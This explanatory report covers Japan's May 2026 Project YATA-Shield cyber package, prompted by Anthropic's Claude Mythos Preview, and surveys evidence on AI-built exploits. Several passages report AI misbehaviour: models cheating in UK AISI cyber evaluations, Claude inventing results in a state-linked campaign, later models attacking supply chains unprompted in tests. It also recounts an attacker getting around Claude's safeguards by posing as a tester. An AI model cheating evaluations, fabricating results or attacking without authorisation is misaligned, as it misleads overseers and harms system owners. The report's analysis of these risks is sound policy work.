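# Prime Minister Takaichi's May 2026 order and Japan's package to protect critical infrastructure from AI-enabled cyberattacks

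## Background: software flaws, critical infrastructure and Japan's cyber authorities

Project YATA-Shield is a package of cybersecurity measures that the Japanese government adopted on 18 May 2026, six days after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told her ministers to prepare quickly for cyberattacks that use advanced AI models. The package covers operators of essential services in 15 sectors, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. It also contains requests to software vendors and government bodies. YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the sacred mirror Yata no Kagami. The government wants the country to see the threat as accurately as a mirror reflects things, according to the health ministry's slides on the package, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*.

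The immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), it can find security flaws in large codebases and demonstrate that an attacker could use them, with less human guidance than earlier models needed. Anthropic kept the model off general sale and shared it through Project Glasswing, a programme for selected defenders whose first members included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026).

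### The life of a software flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in its configuration, that an attacker can use. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit are separate tasks, and many flaws remain in old code for years without anyone doing either.

A software flaw may be found by the vendor's own engineers, an outside researcher, a criminal or an intelligence service. A well-meaning outsider reports it privately to the vendor, which specialists call disclosure. The vendor reproduces the problem, writes a patch (a software update that removes the flaw), tests it and releases it to customers, usually with a notice describing what it repairs. The patch protects customers only once they install it, and before that they must learn that it exists, work out which machines run the affected software and check that the update breaks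 nothing.

A hypothetical timeline shows when attackers can exploit a software flaw. A researcher finds a flaw in a remote-access product on 1 March and tells the vendor the same day. The vendor releases a patch on 1 May, and a hospital that uses the product installs it on 1 August.

No patch exists from March to May, so an attacker who has independently found the same flaw has a zero-day. Igai (2015), an official of the government's cybersecurity centre, defined a zero-day attack in *2020年に向けた政府のサイバーセキュリティの取組* as one that uses a flaw that has been neither repaired nor made public. Defenders who hear of such a flaw early can only work around it, for instance by switching off the affected function or restricting who can access the machine.

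From May to August the hospital has a known but unpatched flaw. In one respect it is worse off than before, because the vendor's notice has made the flaw public and anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. An attacker no longer needs to find the flaw, only to build an exploit before the hospital installs the update.

Attackers can do great damage with known flaws. In *サイバーセキュリティに関する政府・国土交通省の取組*, Nagai (2025), a transport ministry official, sorted well-known attacks by method. He listed the 2017 WannaCry ransomware and the 2022 attack on a large Osaka hospital as break-ins that mainly use known flaws. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment.) He associated zero-days with more patient intruders, who work their way into the systems that control physical equipment and wait there, as in the Volt Typhoon campaign. His chart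 gives examples but no totals, so it does not show how much of the harm comes from each method.

AI could shorten the attacker's work in both periods. In *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), the advisory to infrastructure operators that accompanied the package, the National Cybersecurity Office warned that misuse of such models would make the time from discovery to attack extremely short and leave operators with many flaws to handle at once. The office also expected vendors to find and repair flaws faster with the same tools. Faster repairs help, but customers have to install each additional patch. A hospital that patches within two weeks is fairly safe if an exploit takes weeks to build, but it is exposed for nearly the whole two weeks if an exploit takes only hours.

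### Why infrastructure operators patch slowly

Installing a patch often requires a restart. An office laptop can restart overnight, but the systems that balance a power grid, direct trains or hold a hospital's patient records are needed at all hours. A careful operator first tests the patch on a copy of the system, if one exists, and then waits for scheduled maintenance to install it.

Operators have a reason for this caution, because an outage caused by a faulty update breaches the government's service levels just as one caused by an attack does. The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters set out these levels in its 2022 action plan for critical infrastructure, *重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティに係る行動計画*. In electricity, a malfunction should not cut off 100,000 kilowatts or more for ten minutes or longer. Broadcasters should not go off the air for 15 minutes. For gas, the threshold is an interruption to 30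 customers.

Operators had also learned to fear other dangers more than attacks. The Strategic Headquarters named natural disasters and poor management as the main causes of recent outages. An engineer who postpones a risky update avoids the familiar danger of an outage but accepts a greater risk of attack, which used to seem remote. That choice is reasonable as long as attackers are slow or few.

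In July 2023 ransomware disabled the computer system that runs the container terminals at the port of Nagoya. The terminals took 59 hours and 45 minutes to reopen fully, and Toyota temporarily halted work at four sites that assemble parts, according to another transport ministry official, Ikemitsu (2023), in *経済安全保障推進法に基づく制度とサイバーセキュリティに関する国土交通省の取組*. An operator can take the case as a reason either to patch quickly or never to change a working system.

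Attackers have also reached control systems with no connection to outside networks, as the Strategic Headquarters noted in the action plan. Some operators had trusted this separation to protect systems with unpatched flaws. Staff shortages are worst outside the big cities, where local companies and municipalities often lack the people and information to defend themselves alone, according to *サイバーセキュリティ政策の動向* (2026), a chapter of the communications ministry's white paper.

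In the May 2026 advisory, the NCO and its partner ministries called for fast decisions on each flaw but accepted that operators might have to weigh business continuity. They recommended that operators decide in advance who would make these decisions and how.

### The 15 sectors

Japanese policy defines critical infrastructure as services that are extremely hard to replace and whose failure would seriously harm daily life or the economy. The March 2024 version of the action plan names 15 sectors. The table lists each sector, the ministry that supervises it, and some of the operators and systems the plan covers.

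| Sector | Supervising ministry | Operators | Examples of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | Communications ministry | Major telecoms carriers, broadcasters, cable television | Networks, broadcast scheduling |
| Finance | Financial Services Agency | Banks, insurers, securities firms, exchanges, payment services | Account systems, trading, clearing |
| Aviation | Transport ministry | Main scheduled airlines | Flight operations, booking, maintenance |
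| Airports | Transport ministry | Major airport and terminal operators | Security monitoring, baggage handling |
| Railways | Transport ministry | JR companies, large private railways | Train control, power, seat reservations |
| Electricity | Economy ministry | Grid companies, major generators | Power control, smart meters |
| Gas | Economy ministry | Major gas companies | Plant control, remote monitoring |
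| Government services | Communications ministry | Local governments | Municipal information systems |
| Medical care | Health ministry | Hospitals and clinics, except small ones | Patient records, clinical support |
| Water | Transport ministry | Water suppliers, except small ones | Monitoring and control of waterworks |
| Logistics | Transport ministry | Large logistics companies | Delivery, cargo tracking, warehouses |
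| Chemicals | Economy ministry | Major petrochemical companies | Plant control |
| Credit cards | Economy ministry | Main card companies, payment agents, credit bureaus | Card payments, credit information |
| Petroleum | Economy ministry | Major refiners and distributors | Orders, production, shipping |
| Ports | Transport ministry | Major port transport companies and port authorities | Container terminal systems |

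The operators in the "government services" row are prefectures and municipalities. The package addresses central ministries and agencies separately, as government bodies.

The list of critical infrastructure sectors changes with events. A December 2022 chart in NISC's *我が国のサイバーセキュリティ戦略について* (2022) shows 14 sectors, not including ports, and puts water under the health ministry. Ports were on the list by March 2024, after the Nagoya outage in summer 2023. Water has since moved to the transport ministry. Postal services became the sixteenth sector on 31 July 2026, according to the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定* (2026).

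### Who does what

The Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet committee that adopts national plans and standards, is at the top of Japan's cyber authorities. Since July 2025, the prime minister has chaired it and every minister has been a member, according to the communications ministry. Takaichi, who gave the May 2026 order, therefore also heads the body that sets cybersecurity policy.

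The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) does the committee's staff work. The government created it in July 2025, after parliament passed the active cyber defense law, to replace a weaker centre known as NISC. According to the law firm Mori Hamada in Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the NCO also watches for intrusions into the government's own systems, gives advice, conducts audits and coordinates policy across the government. Its chief, National Cyber Director Yoichi Iida, told Bloomberg News in December 2025 that Japan still lagged behind the United States and Europe and that the effort to improve had "just started", according to Insurance Journal's *Japan’s Cyber Chief Warns Nation Still Behind on Cybersecurity* (2025).

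The four ministries and the Financial Services Agency in the table supervise the operators day to day. Each oversees the industries it already regulates and writes or encourages security rules for them. These range from compulsory statutory standards to guidelines that a company may adapt. Railways, for example, use the transport ministry's *鉄道分野における情報セキュリティ確保に係る安全ガイドライン* (2026), which reached its sixth edition in April 2026, twenty years after the first.

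Three other bodies matter for the package:

- The police investigate cybercrime. They also exchange information with operators through local councils on cyberterrorism. Under the action plan, a company that falls victim to a crime decides for itself whether to go to them; in the May advisory, officials asked operators to consult them.
- The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) is the public body for IT security. It publishes guidance for companies, trains specialists for industry and runs a scheme through which infrastructure operators share information about attacks.
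- Japan AISI, the country's AI Safety Institute, provides technical support under the package, mainly on the side of finding and repairing flaws. The government plans to strengthen it considerably, Shimizu and Ishikawa report. It is a different organisation from the UK AISI, the British institute that tested Mythos Preview.

The argument for dividing the work this way is that the transport ministry understands railways and the Financial Services Agency understands banks, while a small central office could hardly understand both. The division also follows from the law. The Basic Act on Cybersecurity of 2014 makes the state responsible for overall policy, but calls only for operators to make voluntary efforts to protect themselves and to try to cooperate with official measures.

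Under the action plan, a railway company that finds an intruder in its reservation system informs the transport ministry, even if it knows only part of what happened. A liaison officer there, who also holds a post in the Cabinet Secretariat, passes the report to the NCO. If other companies could have the same weakness, the NCO removes details that would identify the railway and sends a warning to the liaison officers of the ministries concerned. They forward it to the CEPTOAR, the information-sharing group that each sector maintains, which sends it to its members. Because each handover takes time, in an emergency the company can alert the NCO and the ministry simultaneously, and the NCO can contact operators directly.

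The system also depends on what companies choose to disclose. Some laws require operators to report particular failures, and the active cyber defense law adds further duties. In other cases, the action plan leaves operators to judge whether sharing the information is appropriate.

NISC had no authority to issue orders to private companies, fine them or investigate them, according to DataGuidance. The NCO has a stronger position. MLex's *Japan releases national cybersecurity strategy* reported that the December 2025 strategy concentrated threat analysis, and action to neutralise threats, in the new office. But responsibility for communicating with industry is still divided. The NCO, the Cabinet Office's economic security staff, the National Police Agency, the defence ministry and all five supervisors jointly issued the operators' advisory of 18 May 2026. In it, they asked operators to report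 any attack they noticed, or signs of one, to the NCO through the ministry that regulates them.

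## How strong the evidence of the threat was

According to IPA's *AIセキュリティ短信 2026年6月号* (2026), a digest of AI security news, Project YATA-Shield rests on the premise that high-performance AI cuts the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from months to hours. The advisory to operators added that they would have to handle many more flaws at once. When the ministries adopted the package on 18 May 2026, the best-known evidence for both claims came from Anthropic, which had built the model in question, and from tests by the UK AISI. Direct measurements of how fast a model can build exploits followed only in June.

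### What Anthropic published on 7 April

Anthropic's researchers had spent several weeks using Mythos Preview to search widely used software for flaws. They put each program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a vulnerability and let it work alone (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*). A second copy of the model then discarded trivial findings.

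Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced thousands of serious and previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for security. It let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had survived for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. A thousand search runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings.

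Mythos Preview's biggest improvement over earlier models was in building exploits. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

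Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld their details, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that some of their claims were hard to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of the withheld reports so they could later prove they had not invented the reports. Professional contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The count of "thousands" of serious flaws was therefore partly extrapolated from that sample.

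Most of the findings were still confirmed as real when reviewers checked more of them. They had examined 1,752 and confirmed 90.6%, according to later Anthropic figures quoted by the security writer Davi Ottenheimer, a critic of the company. Finding flaws had become much faster than repairing them. Anthropic had disclosed 530 flaws, but vendors had patched only 75.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model

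Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities soon, and it expected some of their users to be dangerous. It wanted the makers of the most widely used software to start fixing it before then. Eleven outside organisations joined Project Glasswing at launch, including Cisco, NVIDIA and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

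Before any wider release of such models, Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block dangerous outputs, and it planned to test them on a less capable model. The company was more worried about models exploiting flaws than about models finding them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that their main concern in internal testing was the model's ability to combine several flaws into a complete attack.

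A Japanese power company could benefit from this arrangement without using Mythos, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every customer who installs the update gets the fix. The arrangement would not help with software that no Glasswing member maintained, such as the company's own control programs. None of the eleven partners was Japanese, and access for Japanese defenders was a separate matter.

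According to IPA, Bloomberg reported on 21 April that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos through a supplier's systems despite the restriction. In October 2026 Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals who qualify.

### What the UK AISI tested

The UK AISI published the first outside evaluation, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, on 13 April. The evaluation used two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

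Such exercises test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to link dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also built simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

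A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes equipment that controls physical processes, which makes it more like a power station or waterworks. Mythos Preview failed there in April. The institute said this did not necessarily mean the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the office-computing part of the range.

The test ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The model also started with network access, so the test did not cover the initial break-in. The UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

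In Japan, that result is more worrying for a provincial hospital with one overworked administrator than for a major bank with a security team on duty all night.

On 13 May, five days before the ministries adopted the package, the UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had also solved Cooling Tower. The institute had already published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April.

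| Model | Complete runs of The Last Ones | Complete runs of Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The institute also tracks the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But only six of the institute's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tasks had become too easy to measure the model properly.

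In July 2026 the UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to treat the scores with some caution.

### How exceptional Mythos was

Two security companies soon challenged the idea that only Mythos could do such work. AISLE, which runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws, gave a range of models the code from Anthropic's public examples. All eight models it tested spotted the flaw Anthropic had showcased in the operating system FreeBSD, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

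AISLE had made the task much easier, however. It acknowledged in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026) that it gave the models the faulty function directly, often with hints about what to look for. Mythos Preview had searched entire programs. Recognising a flaw in a short passage of code is easier than finding that passage among thousands of files, although a good search program can help a weaker model narrow the search.

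Vidoc Security used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, two models anyone could buy, and a free coding agent. It reproduced Anthropic's findings in FreeBSD, OpenBSD and the cryptography library Botan, and partly reproduced those in FFmpeg and another cryptography library, wolfSSL, according to PulseAugur's *Public AI models replicate Anthropic's vulnerability research findings*. Vidoc argued in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* that the main ingredients were already public and that the remaining difficulty was making them work reliably. However, Vidoc worked on flaws that Anthropic had already published, so it knew there was something to find.

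GPT-5.5 was a stronger challenge because the UK AISI had tested it on the same range as Mythos, The Last Ones, where it equalled the early version of Mythos Preview. It was also on general sale. The security expert Schneier (2026) pointed this out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, on the same day that the institute published better results for the newer Mythos.

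If public models could do much of the same work, Mythos was less exceptional than Anthropic's announcement suggested, and restricting it gave less protection, since attackers without access to it could use a public model instead. But it would also mean that more people could already find flaws in operators' software, which would strengthen the case for the package.

How much the restriction achieved differs between finding flaws and exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. The version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Restricting Mythos therefore kept a model that was unusually good at building exploits away from most attackers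 for a while.

Epoch AI found the evidence on discovering flaws less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Glasswing had brought a great deal of money to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

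For the Japanese package, it hardly matters whether a better model or a bigger budget caused the surge, because a railway operator has to install the patches either way. The premise that flaws would multiply therefore had good support by June, even though Mythos may not have been the only cause.

### Misuse before May 2026

Laboratory tests of a model do not show what criminals and spies do with it. *高度なサイバー攻撃キャンペーンにおけるAI悪用によるスケール化のインパクトと対策* (Sasaki, 2026), the best Japanese account of actual misuse, came out the day after the package and reviews the known cases. Sasaki is a threat analyst and a researcher at the defence ministry's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS).

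The largest case by number of records was in Mexico. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that an attacker had used Claude to steal about 195 million tax and residents' records from government bodies. The attacker did not have access to Mythos. According to the company Gambit Security, the attacker posed as a legitimate tester to get around Claude's safeguards and turned to ChatGPT when Claude refused. Two of the alleged victims, the national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, denied any damage.

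Sasaki paid more attention to a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms and government agencies. Human operators chose the targets and approved important steps, while Claude did much of the work between those decisions. Claude looked for weaknesses, gathered passwords, sorted stolen data and wrote notes that let another operator take over.

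Attackers had automated much of the initial break-in long before AI. The later stages were harder to automate because every organisation's network is different and an intruder needs experience to move through it unnoticed. If AI can replace some of that experience, a group with a few experts can attack many more organisations. Sasaki considered this a greater change than faster break-ins. It also means that operators need to detect intruders and recover from attacks, as well as patch their systems.

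Other evidence was less alarming. In February 2026 Google reported that groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea were using its Gemini models to choose targets, deceive people and develop tools, but it saw no fundamental change in malicious software. In the Chinese campaign, Claude had invented some of its results, which led Sasaki to doubt how effective the attack had been. He also noted that wider campaigns are easier to detect.

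According to IPA, Google had reported by 12 May, the day of Takaichi's order, that attackers had used AI to discover zero-days. These attacks came before Mythos drew worldwide attention. Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts whose users had misused its models between March 2025 and March 2026. The share of these users it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% over that year, and they shifted from preparing malicious software towards working inside networks they had already entered.

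None of these accounts names a Japanese infrastructure operator as a victim. But they show that attackers were using models weaker than Mythos in real operations, so the government had reason to act before anyone misused a Mythos-class model.

### How fast exploits became

IPA reports that in early May 2026, while developers were still privately handling a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag, an outsider used AI to analyse it, then built and published an exploit. Defenders lost the head start that private disclosure should have given them, an early sign of how AI could upset the usual disclosure timetable.

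A month later, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, measured how quickly AI models could build exploits in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. An N-day is a known but unpatched flaw, like the hospital's between May and August. The researchers gave six models 18 recent security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked them to exploit the flaws the patches fixed. Mythos Preview produced its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a newer public model tested without its safeguards, produced two.

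When the test was repeated with 21 flaws in Windows, for which the models had no source code, Mythos Preview built eight complete exploits for a total of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The other models built none.

Human attackers used to need far longer. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the patch, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. Even a fairly fast patching service is too slow when an exploit takes only hours. Windows Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues expected still greater exposure for industrial control systems and medical devices, which are slow to patch.

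The results also cast doubt on the common practice of using exploitability ratings to decide what to patch first. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered a crash through 13 of them, which is a large step towards an exploit, and gained full control of the machine through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

These experiments support "months to hours" for one stage of an attack. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, not the full browser, and the Windows exploits helped only someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine. TrustedSec's *Mythos Memory Loss and the Part Infosec Keeps Missing* points out that the time between disclosure and attack had been shrinking for years before AI. Most victims are not breached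 through a sophisticated new exploit written by a leading model. But attackers got in by exploiting flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, according to Hive Security (2026), so faster exploits would make one of the main routes into organisations more dangerous.

Newer models continued the trend. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, completed 36.7% of runs in a test of whole attacks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Some later models also attacked without being told to in tests. In September, the UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In October, it examined why Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during one of the institute's own tests.

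Restricting access works only while a few companies control the strongest models. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without a company monitoring their use. In July 2026 the institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the narrower gap held, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview on cyber tasks between August and November 2026.

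## The order of 12 May and the package adopted six days later

In the five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Japanese officials turned first to the banks. US officials had discussed the model with banks in April. On 24 April Japan's finance minister discussed AI threats with the central bank, the stock exchange operator and the country's largest banks, according to *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (Sakamoto, 2026), a survey of the affair by a data scientist at the Daiwa Institute of Research. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) published an emergency proposal on cyber defence in the same fortnight. On 1 May the economy ministry announced that its minister, Ryosei Akazawa, had discussed high-performance AI with infrastructure operators.

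By then the National Cybersecurity Office was apparently also preparing Project YATA-Shield. It had been doing so since just after Anthropic's announcement, in contact with the US government and AI companies, according to a Japanese text that PulseAugur's *Japan secures access to AI model Mythos for cyber defense* quotes without giving its source. This evidence is weak because it is second-hand, but an early start would explain how the ministries finished a nine-part package in six days.

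US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was in Tokyo when Takaichi gave her order. He had dinner with Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama on 11 May and met her again for 35 minutes the next morning. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), she told him that allies should respond together to the cyber threats from better AI, and he agreed. *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026) reported that she also announced a working group of 36 organisations on the risk to the financial system, and that the group would draw on information from the US government. The timing alone does not show that the US government prompted the order.

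### What Takaichi ordered

Takaichi gave the order on 12 May at an informal meeting of cabinet members. She told Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister, who is also responsible for cybersecurity, to compile measures as soon as possible to keep the country secure as frontier AI improved, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*.

Deputy Chief Cabinet Secretary Kei Sato gave a fuller version at a briefing. He said Takaichi told the government "to urgently specify and implement measures to ensure cybersecurity across the entire government". The measures had to cover how critical infrastructure operators respond and how vulnerabilities are found and removed. The English wording comes from *Japan to urgently develop cybersecurity measures due to threats from advanced AI*, a Russian news agency's report republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star,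 so the exact phrasing may have shifted in translation.

Takaichi probably used "across the entire government" in the order to mean that every ministry concerned should contribute, not that she was mainly concerned with the state's own computers. The Japanese summary of the package uses a very similar phrase to describe action by the government as a whole, and only one of the nine measures deals with the state's own systems.

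After the meeting, Matsumoto told reporters that Japan had to stop anyone from misusing Mythos to find flaws and break into Japanese systems. He had little power over who used Mythos to find flaws, since Anthropic controlled access to the model. The ministries could influence how many flaws remained in Japanese systems and how long they went unfixed, which correspond to Takaichi's two headings.

### An instruction, a cabinet decision and a law

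Japanese ministers usually hold a formal cabinet meeting and an informal one back to back. At the formal meeting, they adopt the items on a prepared list. A cabinet decision requires every minister's agreement, and the cabinet is collectively responsible to parliament for it. On the night of 21 October 2025, Takaichi's first cabinet adopted six such items, including the appointment of the government's chief legal adviser. The two meetings that night took 17 minutes in total, according to the official minutes.

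The informal meeting has no such list. Ministers exchange views there, and the prime minister can tell them what she wants done, but the cabinet does not make collective decisions there.

Ministries still have reasons to follow such an instruction. Under the Cabinet Act, the prime minister directs them based on policies the cabinet has decided. The Supreme Court held in the Lockheed bribery case in 1995 that a prime minister may also give ministries guidance on their work without a prior cabinet decision, as long as it does not contradict the cabinet's expressed will. The constitution also lets the prime minister dismiss ministers, so Takaichi could remove one who did not comply.

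The 12 May instruction applied only to the government. It gave power companies, for example, no new legal duties, and neither would the same text adopted by the full cabinet. To force a company to patch its systems or report an attack, the government needs a law or a ministry rule made under one.

The advantage of an instruction over a new law is speed. The active cyber defense law grew out of the national security strategy of December 2022. An expert panel made its recommendations in November 2024 and parliament passed the legislation in May 2025, according to the communications ministry's white paper. The law will not be fully in force until autumn 2027. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a new law would have come too late for the first wave of flaws.

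Takaichi could also have used a more formal body, the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, where the minister responsible for cybersecurity is one of her two deputies. The ministries instead adopted the package at a new meeting of senior officials, and it gained formal standing only later. On 10 July the government's AI headquarters approved a draft basic plan on AI that included stronger infrastructure security under Project YATA-Shield, according to Communications Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi's remarks in the minutes. On 14 July the cabinet adopted revised guidelines for AI policy, apparently the same plan. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* described them as a call for constantly stronger measures against cyberattacks. On 31 July the Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters made Project YATA-Shield one of two top priorities in its annual plan, Shimizu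 and Ishikawa report.

### The ruling party's proposal

On Thursday 14 May Takaichi received Masaaki Taira, who heads the LDP's Headquarters for National Cybersecurity Strategy, a party body separate from the similarly named cabinet committee that she chairs. She told him that finding vulnerabilities was "a race against time" and that she was giving instructions for concrete measures, according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*. Taira gave her a proposal to fundamentally strengthen measures on AI and asked for steps to improve the defences of all infrastructure operators.

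The LDP document of that date mostly covers other subjects, such as the coming revision of the national security strategy, disinformation and a secure cloud for government secrets. The part on Mythos is a two-page annex that describes the situation as an emergency. The party cited predictions that an open model of similar quality was only a few months away.

The annex recommended starting with finance, because financial systems are highly interconnected, process transactions in real time and are likely targets. The NCO would then combine all the ministries' plans into one package. The party also wanted the government to quickly set up a project to give Japan access to new models as they came out, including previews, so that the country could respond early.

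Four days later the ministries adopted a package that matches the annex almost item by item. The annex lists ten tasks and the package has nine measures, divided into the same two groups. Taira delivered his document two days after the order of 12 May, so the order cannot have been a response to it, although the April proposal may have influenced the order. Sato had said that the ministries would develop the package jointly with the ruling coalition. Party and officials therefore probably worked from a shared draft, and the meeting of 14 May made public what they had largely agreed.

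The package omits one of the annex's tasks, securing municipal computer systems, which the annex had listed separately and assigned to the Digital Agency and the communications ministry. Municipalities lost a measure designed for them, although the operator advisory also applies to them as providers of government services.

The main text of the LDP document also called for pooled support that would let municipalities, small companies, hospitals and universities share staff, know-how and systems. None of the nine headings mentions this. Such support would matter most to institutions with too few staff, such as a provincial hospital with one overworked administrator.

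### The nine measures

Senior officials from the NCO, the National Police Agency, the Financial Services Agency, the Digital Agency and the defence ministry attended the meeting on 18 May, the first in a series on cybersecurity and advances in AI. According to Jiji Press, Matsumoto said the whole government would work to build the world's highest resilience. The goal in the LDP document is nearly the same.

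The table lists the nine measures from the government's summary slides. The slides do not assign them to ministries, so the last column shows which bodies the LDP annex had made responsible for the corresponding task.

| Aim | Measure | Responsible bodies in the LDP annex |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | Closer cooperation with foreign governments and large technology firms | NCO, ministries concerned |
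| Finding and fixing flaws | Advisory to software vendors | Economy ministry, NCO |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Technical support from Japan AISI | Cabinet Office, Japan AISI, NCO |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Technology development | Cabinet Office, communications ministry, economy ministry |
| Finding and fixing flaws | Use of high-performance AI to strengthen cyber response | Defence ministry |
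| Preparing operators and government | Advisory to infrastructure operators | NCO |
| Preparing operators and government | Early action in finance, then extension to other sectors | NCO, supervising ministries |
| Preparing operators and government | Support for training specialists | Economy ministry, ministries concerned |
| Preparing operators and government | Measures for government information systems | Digital Agency, ministries concerned |

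The first five measures should produce more patches, and the other four should get them installed. Suppose a Japanese company makes a hospital's patient-record software. Under the first five measures, the company would use a strong AI model to search its own code, and would find and fix 30 flaws in a month. Under the other four, the hospital would know which of its machines run the software, would have decided in advance who can approve a restart, and would install the patches within days.

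If only the first group works, the hospital could end up less safe, because attackers can learn from each patch too. When a vendor publishes 30 patches and its customers install them only every three months, attackers get 30 hints about flaws those customers haven't fixed yet. This is a good reason to put both groups in one package, but it also means the package depends on the operators, who are its slowest participants.

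The ministries could carry out some of the measures immediately. With the package, they published advisories for operators, vendors and government bodies that drew on earlier warnings by the British and American governments. Training and technology development take years, and the slides contain only a heading for each.

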